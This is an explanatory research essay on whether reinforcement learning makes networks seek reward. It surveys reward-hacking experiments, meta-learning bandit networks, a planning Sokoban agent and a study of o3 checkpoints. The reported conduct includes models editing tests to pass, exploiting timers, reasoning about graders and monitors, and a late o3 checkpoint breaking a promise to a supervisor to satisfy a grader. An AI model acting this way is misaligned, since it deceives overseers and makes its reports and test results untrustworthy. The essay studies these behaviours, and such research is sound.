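Yudelson and Ivanov removed this complication in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* (2026). They used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a varied set of exploitable coding tasks, without telling the models about any exploits. Both models found exploits by sampling and learned to use them regularly. Both scored close to zero on the six misalignment tests from MacDiarmid and colleagues, except that Kimi occasionally failed one test it had also failed before training.

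Telling the models during training that exploiting tests was a sign of a dangerous AI did not change these results, even though the models soon resumed exploiting them. The same two models did become broadly misaligned after supervised fine-tuning of the kind used in earlier work, so they were capable of it. In a similar case, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers on the paper's main test after being fine-tuned on examples of reward exploits.

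The absence of documents can't fully explain the difference, because MacDiarmid and colleagues also found wider misbehavior when they described the exploits only in the instructions. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that their more varied tasks may have taught the model separate tricks instead of a single identity as a cheater, but they acknowledge that their training may have been too weak. A commenter on their post says that several unpublished attempts to produce broad misalignment this way had failed, so the published results may make it look more common than it is.

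Exploits did spread to new coding tasks. In one, the researchers expected the model to speed up a calculation by acquiring more processors than allowed. The trained model used other exploits instead, mainly doing the work before the timer started. This may be a new exploit, though the model had learned similar tricks in training.

On other unfamiliar tasks, the models often stopped after trying the first exploit they thought of, even when looking through the available files would have revealed a better one. In a number-guessing game, they took the highest-reward action once they found it, but they seldom explored enough to find it.

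## A recurrent network that learns to follow changing payoffs

A model that switches to a higher-reward action in the middle of a game learns from reward without any change to its weights. Gwern Branwen uses this ability to object to Turner's argument. In the online discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target*, Branwen writes that PPO or REINFORCE can train a network that itself works as a reinforcement learning algorithm. The trained network can optimize for reward even though PPO and REINFORCE only reweight sampled behavior.

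### Two networks and a swap

In Branwen's example, only the left arm of a two-armed bandit pays. REINFORCE trains a network with no inputs until it always pulls left. If the payoffs then swap, the network keeps pulling left because it receives no information about the change. Further training can reverse this behavior, but slowly. Suppose the good arm pays 1 point 80 percent of the time and the bad arm 20 percent, and a softmax policy is pulling left 99 percent of the time when the payoffs swap. With a learning rate of 0.1, it takes about 900 exact gradient updates to return the policy to even odds.

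The other network is recurrent, which means that it carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next. At each step it combines the hidden state h with its last action a and the reward r that followed, and its next action depends on the result:

$$h_t = f_\theta(h_{t-1},\,a_{t-1},\,r_{t-1}), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h_t)$$

Freezing the weights θ stops all policy-gradient updates, but the hidden state still changes with every payoff. Branwen expects such a network to pull the wrong arm perhaps five times after the payoffs swap and then abruptly switch to the right one.

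REINFORCE can train a recurrent network to follow changing payoffs if each training run contains many pulls and the arms sometimes swap partway through. If each arm is the good one half the time, a policy that ignores past payoffs succeeds on an average of 50 percent of pulls, whichever arms it chooses, while one that tracks them can get closer to 80 percent. At first the network changes arms haphazardly. Runs where it happens to leave an arm after several failures tend to score above average, so the updates make leaving after failures more likely.

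### When to switch

Suppose the network has been pulling the good arm, and there is a 5 percent chance that the arms have just swapped. A failure is four times as likely on the bad arm as on the good one. By the same reasoning as with the changed chests, the chance of a swap after k failures in a row is

$$P(\text{swap}\mid k) = \frac{0.05\times 0.8^{k}}{0.05\times 0.8^{k}+0.95\times 0.2^{k}}$$

| Failures in a row | Chance of a swap | Chance that the old arm pays next | Chance that the other arm pays next |
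|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 77% | 23% |
| 1 | 17% | 70% | 30% |
| 2 | 46% | 53% | 47% |
| 3 | 77% | 34% | 66% |

The old arm is still the slightly better choice after two failures, so the network should switch after the third. If the arms could swap before every pull, again with a probability of 5 percent, the chance that the other arm is now better would reach 51 percent after two failures, and the network should switch then.

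Because a success cancels exactly one failure, the hidden state needs to hold only one number, failures minus successes. The network should switch when that number reaches three. After a real swap, reaching three takes five pulls on average. If there was no swap, the chance of ever reaching three is only 1 in 64.

### The 2016 experiments

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained small recurrent networks on bandits using an actor-critic method, a policy gradient that takes its baseline from a critic. The networks received their last action and its reward as inputs. In the simplest test, they trained for 20,000 episodes of 100 pulls, each with a new pair of arms with random payoffs. The researchers then froze the weights and tested the networks on new bandits. Networks from the best 5 of 100 training settings lost less reward than two standard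 hand-designed algorithms, but more than the Gittins index, an optimal strategy for such problems. Networks without the reward input did no better than chance.

In another test, the payoffs changed during each episode, slowly in some episodes and quickly in others. The frozen network again did better than the standard algorithms, and it gave recent payoffs more weight when they were changing quickly. In effect, it adjusted its own learning rate, even though the training algorithm's learning rate was zero.

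The networks also learned to give up reward for information. In a bandit with 11 arms, one of the first ten paid 5 points and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh paid at most 1 point, but the amount showed which arm paid 5. With five pulls per episode, the network learned to pull the eleventh arm first and then the best arm four times. This earns about 20.6 points on average, compared with 11 for trying the first ten arms one by one.

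In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) independently trained recurrent networks in a similar way with another policy-gradient method. With ten arms and 100 pulls, their network earned 83.5 points on average, compared with 82.8 for the Gittins index and 49.9 for random choices. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it earned 438.9, compared with 463.7 for the Gittins index. The same kind of network matched the Gittins index when trained to imitate it. The network could therefore represent a better strategy than the one policy-gradient training found, which somewhat supports the reach claim.

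The training tasks also affected what these networks learned. Some of Wang and colleagues' networks trained on pairs of arms in which a high payoff for one meant a low payoff for the other. They did well on new pairs of this kind but did worse than other networks when the two payoffs were unrelated.

Branwen describes the learned algorithm as model-based, meaning that it predicts the results of actions from a model of the environment, but the evidence for this is weaker. In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, the first choice usually led to one of two places but sometimes to the other, and only one place gave good rewards. After a reward in the less likely place, the network tended to change its first choice, as a planner would. But the researchers suspect that it did this without planning, because a suitable summary of past events can produce the same choices.

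### DeepMind's adaptive agent

The largest test of the idea outside language models is AdA, DeepMind's agent from *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). AdA acts in a simulated 3D world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Each task has a goal and rules for what happens when certain objects meet. For example, both objects might disappear and new ones take their place. Some of the rules are hidden, so the agent has to experiment. It gets several trials at each task and keeps its memory between trials. Its inputs include its previous reward and a coded description of the goal.

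After training AdA, the researchers froze its weights and tested it on 1,000 new tasks. Extra trials improved its score on more than 80 percent of them. It typically tried combinations of objects until it found a solution, then carried out that solution more efficiently. On 30 hand-designed tasks, AdA improved over repeated trials about as fast as human players, though the humans reported a lag in the controls. It failed a task that required using one object to move another, which was extremely rare in training.

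When the researchers varied the design, an ordinary recurrent network did not adapt, but one with an attention mechanism did. Attention lets the network look up specific past events. Choosing tasks at the edge of the agent's ability worked much better than choosing them at random, and agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks adapted better than those trained on 200 million.

AdA is weaker evidence about policy gradients than the bandit networks are. Its training algorithm also learns a model that predicts rewards several steps ahead, so it isn't one of the methods Turner's 2023 argument covers. But AdA shows how much a network can learn to do with frozen weights if its memory and training tasks are rich enough.

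### Language models trained over several attempts

A language model can use the text of its earlier attempts as memory. Researchers call this kind of learning, in which the weights stay fixed, in-context reinforcement learning. *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (2026) points out that it is unsurprising in a network trained to imitate a known learning algorithm. Networks trained only to choose good actions, which are the ones that matter for Branwen's objection, can also come to behave like such an algorithm.

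Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model up to three attempts at each task, with a written reflection after each failure. Policy-gradient training credited each attempt with its own reward plus 60 percent of the credit for the next attempt, so a failed first attempt that led to a success could still be reinforced. Success rates exceeded those of ordinary reinforcement learning on the same number of attempts by 11 percentage points on a box-pushing puzzle, 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on a simulated shopping site.

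In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the researchers tested whether this ability carries over to new games. They used GRPO to train models on five games, including Wordle and blackjack, with three attempts at each problem and a reward equal to the number of successes. They then tested the models on mazes and on Mastermind, a code-guessing game, neither of which had appeared in training. These are the success rates of an 8-billion-parameter model on its third attempt:

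| Training | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 22% | 27% |
| Ordinary GRPO, one attempt at a time | 45% | 21% |
| GRPO over three attempts | 55% | 59% |

The model trained over three attempts improved with each attempt, while the one trained on single attempts soon stopped improving or got worse. After failing in the maze, the first model also explored more new squares.

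These gains don't show that the model was following reward, because past attempts also contain other useful information. A failed attempt at a maze reveals where the walls are, and a wrong guess in Mastermind brings feedback about the code. To separate the effect of reward from the effect of this other information, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, showed language models their past attempts with true rewards, reversed rewards, random rewards or none. The models had no special training for this. On programming problems and simulated science tasks, a 9-billion-parameter model improved by nearly the same amount in every condition, even when its worst attempts were labeled as its best.

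In a stricter comparison, Kwon and colleagues kept the past attempts the same and changed only the rewards. True rewards gave the best results in 14 of 360 combinations of model and programming problem. In another 133, the model improved but did at least as well with false rewards. The six models were small or mid-sized, so larger ones may use rewards more. But a model that improves with practice may just be imitating or varying its earlier attempts, so improvement alone is not evidence that it contains a reward-following algorithm.

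### What the bandit refutes

The recurrent network shows that policy-gradient updates can train a network to seek reward even though the updates themselves don't seek it. The contrary argument fails even when limited, as Turner limited it, to algorithms without a model of the environment, because such an algorithm can still train a network that responds to reward within seconds, long before any update could change its weights.

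But this only works if the network's inputs include past rewards, or at least observations that reveal them, and if the best action varies across its training tasks. If the left arm had been the good one in every training run, always pulling left would have earned the most, so the updates would not have favored a network that used its reward input. The same is true of the trash robot, which has one fixed task.

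Even training on varied tasks may teach a network to adapt only within limits. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simulated-car policy trained with a memory of about 20 episodes. With its weights frozen, the policy averaged a return of 0.91 in the 20th episode on a task but only 0.05 in the 100th, although its memory never held more steps than it had in training.

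The example is consistent with the claim that updates reinforce only sampled behaviors, since the network sampled the behavior of leaving an arm after failures and the updates reinforced it. Nearly every history is new, because 100 pulls that each pay or don't pay allow 2¹⁰⁰ sequences, but as with the ten-step problems, the network handles a new sequence with steps it has practiced. A developer could predict what the network would do after a swap from how it responded to failures, but not just from which arm it usually pulled in training.

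Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thinks people make too much of such results. He calls them "extremely basic RL theory" in a comment on the forum post *matt botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*. He argues that when a policy can't observe which arm is good, the best one has to depend on past observations, and that people call this a learning algorithm only because bandit researchers use that term. This is a fair description of the mechanism, and Branwen also notes that a one-line rule could replace the network. But a simple rule that raises reward in new situations is enough to refute the inference.

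### Turner's likely reply

One reply, suggested by Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, is that a bandit can't offer a choice between reward and completing the task, because getting payoffs is the whole task. Reward also appears in two places in the experiment, the weight update and the network's input. After the researchers freeze the weights, the updates stop but the network behaves as before, so it must be following the input, much as the CoinRun agent ran to the wall. If someone fed it false payoffs, it would follow those.

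This reply is right about what a bandit can show. A network with 48 hidden units, the size Wang and colleagues used for their bandits, almost certainly has no concept of its own training. But the distinction offers little reassurance about more capable agents. The bandit network doesn't tamper with the input because it can only pull two arms, whereas a more capable agent might, as in Cohen's example of the box and the camera.

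A better defense of Turner is that the network responds only to the kinds of evidence that training taught it to use. Branwen adds in *when is reward ever the optimization target* that if an input indicated which arm gave a reward, the network would learn to use it and could switch arms without a single failure. But it would have to learn this during training. If the engineer added the input afterward, the network would not have learned to use it, whereas an agent that pursued reward in general would look for ways to use any new information about rewards. Training on more varied tasks should narrow this difference, and a pretrained language model can already use a message about which action is rewarded.

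An agent like AdA would allow a fairer test than a bandit, because it receives a description of its goal as well as its past rewards. Researchers could change the payoffs to contradict the stated goal, then observe which the agent followed over repeated trials.

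## A Sokoban agent that learned to plan

The bandit network only has to react to payoffs it has already received. It doesn't need to plan ahead, because a bad pull affects only one payoff and leaves the arms unchanged. But in the puzzle game Sokoban, one bad move can make a level impossible to finish. An ordinary policy-gradient method can train a network to play Sokoban well, and researchers have since found plans inside such networks.

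### Why one push can lose the game

The player moves around a grid of walls and floor squares and has to get every box onto a target square. Walking into a box pushes it one square, but the player can't pull. To push a box left, the player has to stand on its right, so a box in a corner can never move again. Other mistakes take longer to show, such as pushing a box onto the nearest target, where it can block the only corridor to the other targets.

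In the usual setup, the agent earns 1 point for putting a box on a target, loses 1 for removing it, and earns 10 for finishing the level. Suppose placing the nearest box immediately would block the corridor, while placing the boxes in the right order would finish the level in 30 moves. With a discount factor of 0.97, the 10 points for finishing are now worth 10 × 0.97³⁰, or about 4 points. The right order is therefore better, but the agent has to recognize this long before it gets the reward. As *SokoBench* (2026) notes, Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time.

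### A network without a planner

Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a recurrent network called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). Its memory has the same layout as the board, with a list of numbers for each square. In each round of computation, the network updates every square's numbers based on those of neighboring squares, using the same weights for every square. The main version has three layers and runs them three times before each move.

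Guez and colleagues trained DRC with an actor-critic method, as Wang and colleagues had done with their bandit networks. DRC takes a picture of the board and outputs probabilities for moving up, down, left and right. Unlike AlphaZero, it has no built-in rules or search procedure.

The levels were computer-generated, with four boxes on a 10-by-10 board including the outer walls. After a billion training steps on a set of 900,000 levels, DRC solved 99 percent of a separate test set. An agent with a built-in component for simulating the game solved 84 percent in the same comparison, though its designers had reported 90 percent under somewhat different conditions. On levels chosen for their difficulty, the best DRC agent solved 80 percent.

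DRC also behaved like a planner in other ways. After training on levels with four boxes, its success rate fell by only 3.5 percent on levels with seven. When Guez and colleagues made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start, the agents solved about 5 percent more levels of medium difficulty. The picture of the board didn't change during those steps, so the gain must have come from the extra computation.

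Training on only 1,000 levels gave worse results, even on those levels. Guez and colleagues think that a large, varied set contains easier levels that prepare the agent for harder ones. They point out that a network can memorize a level only if it succeeds on it at some point. The agent therefore had to learn to plan from sampled successes, as the claim that updates reinforce only sampled behaviors implies.

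### Reading future moves from the network

Good rules of thumb might produce the same behavior without a plan, so researchers looked inside trained DRC networks with probes, which are simple formulas fitted to predict something from a network's internal numbers. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict, for each square, whether the agent would push a box off it and, if so, in which direction it would next do so. The probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer of the network stored for that square. It computed a weighted sum of those numbers for each of the five possible answers (four directions or never), using a different set of weights for each, and predicted the answer with the highest sum.

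The probe had only 160 adjustable weights. A more powerful one might solve the puzzle itself, and its success would then reveal little about the network. Bush and colleagues also trained similar probes on the picture of the board, and these did far worse, so the information about future pushes must come from the network's own computation.

The predictions form arrows on the board, which usually join into routes from boxes to targets. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC agent and tested probes on difficult levels. Their box probe correctly predicted more than 90 percent of pushes 50 steps before they happened.

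### Changing the plan

Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe detects. To test whether it does, researchers change the network's internal numbers so that the probe gives a different answer, then observe whether the agent acts differently.

If h is the list of numbers and p the probe's weights for "push up," the probe's score for that answer is their dot product, h · p. Taufeeque and colleagues made the smallest change to h that raises the score to a chosen value α:

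$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,\max(0,\;\alpha - h\cdot p)$$

For example, if h = (2, 1) and p = (3, 4), the score is 10. To raise it to 30, the formula adds (2.4, 3.2) to h, which gives (4.4, 4.2), with a score of 30.

Bush and colleagues used a simpler method, adding the probe's weights to the network's activations. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. To change its route, they added the weights for "never" at squares on the short route and the weights for the required direction at the start of the long one. When the agent itself had to walk the route, it took the long one and solved the level in 90 to 99 percent of cases, depending on which layer they changed. The success rate was 56 to 81 percent when it had to push a box along the route. Random changes of similar size were much less effective.

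Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test in which they changed single pushes on difficult levels. The agent pushed the box in the new direction 49 percent of the time. Many failures occurred because the new push would have trapped a box, and the agent avoided it. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the rate rose to 82 percent.

When the researchers forced a poor plan on the agent and then stopped interfering, it usually found a better one. The network therefore keeps revising its plan as it plays, so a single edit doesn't control it for long.

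### Walking in circles to gain time

The agent's plans improve when it has more time to think. In Taufeeque and colleagues' tests, six extra thinking steps at the start raised its success rate by 4.7 percent. On the levels it solved only with this extra time, the agent placed its first box about four steps too early without it. More than 16 extra steps brought slightly less benefit.

The agent also found a way to get extra planning time on its own. Early in a level, it often walks in a circle without touching a box, even though it loses 0.1 points for every step. During these circles, the decoded plan grows by about 2.0 squares per step, compared with 1.4 at similar times in other runs. When the researchers forced the agent to think for six steps first, about three-quarters of the early circles disappeared.

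Policy-gradient training can explain this habit. An untrained agent often walks in circles by chance. Once the network has begun to form plans, a delay before a difficult push gives it more time to plan, so runs with the delay should score better on average. The updates then make the delay more likely, even if the network doesn't represent why the delay helps.

### A plan or a search

Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish a plan, which is a sequence of future actions, from a search, which generates several full or partial plans, predicts how each will turn out and selects the best. A driver who follows a memorized route has a plan but isn't searching.

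Bush and colleagues think DRC does something like a two-way search. Their pictures of its developing plans show several routes growing at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, until they meet. Sometimes the network forms a direct route that is blocked, then replaces it with a longer one.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues also saw the network replace one plan with another, but they found no sign that it assigned values to rival plans and compared them. A probe for the critic's prediction could recover the value of the whole situation but not the values of separate plans. The number of thinking steps a level needed was only weakly related to how many positions a standard search program had to examine. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search. Failing to find values for separate plans with simple probes is weak evidence that those values don't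 exist.

Some of the same researchers later studied the network's weights directly. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that individual numbers in the network's memory stand for directions. If the number for "right" is high at a square, the agent will tend to push a box right from there. The network builds routes out of these numbers as follows:

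1. The picture of the board activates directions next to boxes and targets.
2. Each active direction activates the same direction on the next square, which extends the route in a straight line. Weaker connections allow it to turn.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. These spread back along a blocked route and erase it, so another route can replace it.
4. If two directions compete for the next push from a square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

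Of the 96 numbers the network stores per square, 59 help represent routes. When the researchers repeatedly erased these 59, the agent's success rate on medium levels fell by 58 percent. Erasing the other 37 lowered it by 11 percent, and erasing 37 chosen at random from the 59 lowered it by 41 percent. To test the third step, they made the negative numbers at obstacles positive. For moves planned well in advance, this stopped the network from erasing the neighboring part of the route in 85 percent of cases.

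The network builds competing routes and rejects blocked ones, as a search does. The connections that extend a route contain part of a model of the game, because they encode where a push will move a box. But the fourth step doesn't meet the strict definition, because the network doesn't seem to choose between routes by predicting their reward.

In one experiment, the researchers gave the network two partly built routes for the same box, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing two squares. The network chose the longer route, although each extra step would lose points. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. The network normally prefers short routes because they take fewer rounds to complete, so this simple rule gives nearly the same result as comparing the points each route would lose.

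Whether this counts as search is now mostly a question of definition. Taufeeque and colleagues liken the strengths of the routes to a value function and call the agent a mesa-optimizer, a term for a trained system that pursues goals through internal reasoning. That description is reasonable if pursuing a goal means building and revising routes toward it, but it would mislead readers who took it to mean that the network calculates how much reward each plan will earn.

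### Other networks and follow-ups in 2026

The same structures appeared in four more DRC networks trained from different random starts. In the main network, mutual suppression between directions was in place after 19 million of the 2 billion training steps. Taufeeque and colleagues could also decode future pushes from a network without memory, so recurrence isn't essential for representing a plan. However, that network had to recompute its plan before every move and solved fewer of the difficult levels.

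*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) compared many Sokoban networks with similar computing budgets. Recurrent networks did best with two to four layers, while those without recurrence still improved at 16 layers under the largest budget. One would expect this if recurrent networks can spread planning over several moves.

In October 2026, Du and Chung gave a team of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it formed plans (*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*). Without internet access, the agents recovered an average of 8.33 of 11 findings from Bush and colleagues' paper, though not the one about planning in both directions. They were better at decoding the network's future moves than at changing its plans or explaining how it formed them. This supports the basic result, although the agents' training data may have included material about the original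 paper.

It is less clear how common learned planning is outside Sokoban. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025), Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues used PPO to train a recurrent network in a simulated world with food, water and predators. The network explored each new area, then returned directly to food patches it had found. This resembles planning, but an agent could do the same by remembering where the food was and moving toward it. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a version of Pac-Man, but they consider it an open question whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in any environment.

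### Larger boards

DRC's final layers accept only boards of the size used in training, so the original agent can't play on larger ones. The recurrent part doesn't have this limit, because it applies the same weights at every square. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) replaced the final layers with a small formula that reads the next move from the recurrent part, which they didn't retrain. They fitted the formula to the original agent's choices, and it matched those choices 78 percent of the time on new medium levels.

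They then tested the modified agent on collections of levels from a Sokoban website:

| Board size | Levels | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10 squares in each direction | 486 | 221 (45%) |
| More than 10 squares in one direction | 203 | 38 (19%) |
| More than 10 squares in both directions | 484 | 64 (13%) |

The 64 successes show that the learned procedure can work on larger boards, but it usually failed there. Board size was only part of the difficulty, since the modified agent also failed more than half of the small levels. Many of those levels were much harder than the training levels, and the new output formula was less accurate than the original layers.

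A simpler test isolated the effect of distance. The agent had to push boxes along a zigzag corridor that left it little choice of route. It solved every version up to 15 by 15 squares and failed from 16 by 16 upward, regardless of how much thinking time it had.

The study of the weights explains why. The signal that extends a route weakens with every square, and training on small boards had made it only strong enough for short routes. Suppose each extension keeps 80 percent of the signal, so that 3.5 percent is left after 15 squares. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 would raise the share kept at each extension to 96 percent, leaving 54 percent after 15 squares. In the real network, the same change to the relevant weights let the agent solve zigzags up to 25 by 25 and one kind of level up to 40 by 40. A larger increase could make the signals chaotic, and the network then got stuck on wrong routes.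 In the toy example, multiplying by 1.4 would make the signal grow by 12 percent per square.

So the network had learned a procedure that could solve larger levels, but its weights were suited to the distances in its training levels. Policy-gradient updates did not strengthen the signal further because no training level required it.

### New solutions from a reinforced procedure

A typical solution takes about 30 moves, and there are 4³⁰, or about a billion billion, possible sequences of that length. Training included only one or two billion moves in total, yet the agent solved 99 percent of the test levels, none of which it had played before. As in the language-model examples, the reach claim fails if a "strategy" means a complete solution. But DRC does more than carry out practiced steps more reliably, because it can represent most of a new route before the first push and reject routes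 without trying them on the board.

In training, the agent sampled moves that came from early, unreliable versions of its planning procedure, and successful runs reinforced the weights that produced them. The resulting procedure can produce actions that were never sampled, but only within its competence. The agent couldn't solve the 16-by-16 zigzag, even though it had practiced the moves thousands of times, because the plan had to extend farther than the network could extend it.

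The routes an agent took in training are therefore a poor guide to its next route, and a developer can learn more by examining the agent's procedure. Researchers could use probes to detect a push 50 steps in advance, and by studying the weights they found out why the agent failed on larger boards and how to improve it. But they knew what to look for because Sokoban has only four directions and a visible board. Finding the right concepts would be much harder in a system that acts in the wider world.

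As far as anyone has found, DRC's plans are about boxes, and the results don't show that it plans for reward. Its routes start from boxes and targets, but moving boxes onto targets also earned points in training, so we can't tell from its success which goal it pursues. CoinRun had the same problem because the coin and the wall coincided. DRC doesn't receive its reward as an input, so unlike the bandit network, it couldn't respond if the payoffs changed. Its choice of the 13-square route is also hard to explain as an attempt to maximize points.

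## Whether o3 checkpoints do what they believe is rewarded

The Sokoban agent's success couldn't show whether it was trying to earn points or to put boxes on targets. Language models allow a better test, because researchers can change what a model believes a grader rewards and see whether its behavior changes too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) did this with versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The study, by OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, is the most direct test so far of the goal claim.

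Reward-seeking here means the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader may be the program that scores answers in training, a test's scoring system, or a monitor that checks the model in everyday use. A model that scores well isn't necessarily reward-seeking. A model can also be more reward-seeking in some situations than in others, such as when it writes code that has to pass tests.

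### Reasoning about graders

The researchers used checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in training, from the part of o3's reinforcement learning that was meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that over this training the model reasoned more and more about how someone might be grading or monitoring it. In alignment tests, the share of responses in which it wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although its training had included no alignment tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the trend, because in a test about falsifying logs, reasoning about oversight became steadily more common while response length hardly changed.

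In one case, a user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, and a block of metadata in the prompt described a grader that rewards even numbers. The model decided to satisfy the grader and answered 4. Højmark and colleagues chose this example because it is striking, and the model might just have treated the metadata as a second instruction.

Written reasoning is a poor measure of reward-seeking because a model can act on a belief without mentioning it, and o3 often makes many guesses about a task's purpose before acting. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well either, because capable models can recognize the statement as a test. In two such comparisons, GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, favored the grader by 19 and 40 percentage points. After the researchers added one line labeling the task "subtle_bug," these gaps became −9 and −5.

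### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues therefore instilled beliefs through training, in a procedure called synthetic document fine-tuning:

1. A language model writes about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts, set in a world where OpenAI's grader rewards one style of code, for example single quotation marks. It writes as many again in which another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, wants double quotation marks.
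2. One copy of the model under study trains on all these documents by learning to predict their text.
3. A second copy trains on documents in which the two parties' preferences are the other way round.
4. Both copies then do the same coding tasks, with no mention of either preference in the prompt.

If f is single quotation marks and R is the share of programs that use them, the measure is

$$\text{grader gap} = R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{other party wants the opposite}) - R(\text{grader wants the opposite},\ \text{other party wants } f)$$

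A model that tries to please the grader might use single quotation marks in 80 percent of programs in the first copy and 20 percent in the second, for a gap of +60 points. One that tries to please the leadership would have a gap of −60. If reading about single quotation marks merely made a model use them more, the rate might rise to 70 percent in both copies, and the gap would be zero.

The documents describe what the parties want but never show an AI model complying, because the copies could then imitate that model. The researchers used three pairs of coding styles, none of which affects whether a program is correct. They set the grader's preferences against those of the leadership, those of language model users and, as a control, an invented European Union law.

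### Why one belief would prove little

Suppose a model learned only that the grader prefers single quotation marks and then began to use them. It might be trying to please the grader, or it might have inferred that users want single quotation marks and be trying to help them.

Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem in an early version of the experiment. They trained gpt-oss-120b, an openly released OpenAI model, to please OpenAI's leadership. After it read documents about a European law on how programs should build lists, it reasoned that the leadership would want to comply and built its lists as the law required. Models trained to please different parties changed their behavior about equally, whichever party the documents described, so the change didn't reveal whom a model was trying to please. Making two parties' preferences conflict removes this ambiguity.

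The researchers checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one trained to please users, one the grader and one the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing model still leaned slightly toward the grader. The original gpt-oss-120b had favored the grader over users, and the training moved the gap between the two toward users on all four sets. Changes in the gap are therefore more trustworthy than its absolute size.

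### Coding style at four checkpoints

For each of four o3 checkpoints, the researchers trained 36 copies, one for each combination of three styles, six pairs of parties and two directions. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap in the grader's favor grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest against each of the three other parties. Gaps between those other parties changed much less, so the model hadn't simply become more responsive to any preference it read about.

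The averages combine tasks with different results. On short Python tasks, the grader gap almost certainly grew against every opponent. On a set of standard programming exercises, the estimated probability that it grew was only 60 to 81 percent, depending on the opponent. On coding tasks combined with ethical dilemmas, the gap between grader and users more likely shrank than grew.

The late checkpoint also recalled the documents more often while coding, which could widen the gap even if the model's goals did not change. When the researchers counted only responses whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, the average gap still grew. But on 10 of the 14 sets, this filter kept at most about 1 percent of the early checkpoint's responses, so the check relies on few examples.

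### A promise to a supervisor

The choice of quotation marks has little consequence, so the researchers also wrote documents about honesty. In one version, the grader rewards finishing a task by any means and the leadership demands honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished.

The test was a programming task that required a restricted tool. To get access to the tool, the model had to promise a supervisor never to use it. It could then finish the task only by breaking its promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

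| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief that the grader rewards finishing rather than honesty multiplied the model's odds of breaking a promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. In one late run, the model recalled that the leadership treats any lie as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs unit tests, which would fail if the model gave up, so it made the promise and broke it.

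The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did after reading that the grader rewards finishing, so that belief didn't make it dishonest. The opposite belief did make it mostly honest. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, probably because both drew attention to honesty. A second test, in which the model faces penalties unless it falsifies a report to regulators, also produced a small gap at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

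### Models trained on exploits

Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had used reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks, and both had learned to pass by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues gave these models and the originals the same documents about coding style. For one style, the average gap in the grader's favor was 86 points in the trained gpt-oss-120b, up from 33 in the original, and 15 points in the trained Kimi K2.5, up from 2.

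The documents mentioned no exploits, and a preferred way of building lists is unrelated to editing tests, so learning to exploit tests had apparently made both models more responsive to graders in general. This is a broader change than the spread from one exploit to another described earlier. The sizes of the increases also fit Redwood's independent impression that gpt-oss-120b had learned to seek reward faster and more openly than Kimi.

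Reward-seeking doesn't seem to require exploits, however. OpenAI observed very few successful exploits during the relevant part of o3's training, yet the grader gap grew. One plausible reason is that thinking about what the tests will check also helps a model write a correct program, so training can reinforce this thinking even when the model doesn't cheat.

### From a belief to an action that was never reinforced

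A simple model shows how acting on beliefs about reward could extend what training produces. Let b be +1 if the model believes that the grader rewards finishing and the leadership wants honesty, and −1 if it believes the reverse. If p is the probability of breaking the promise, we can write

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + w\,b$$

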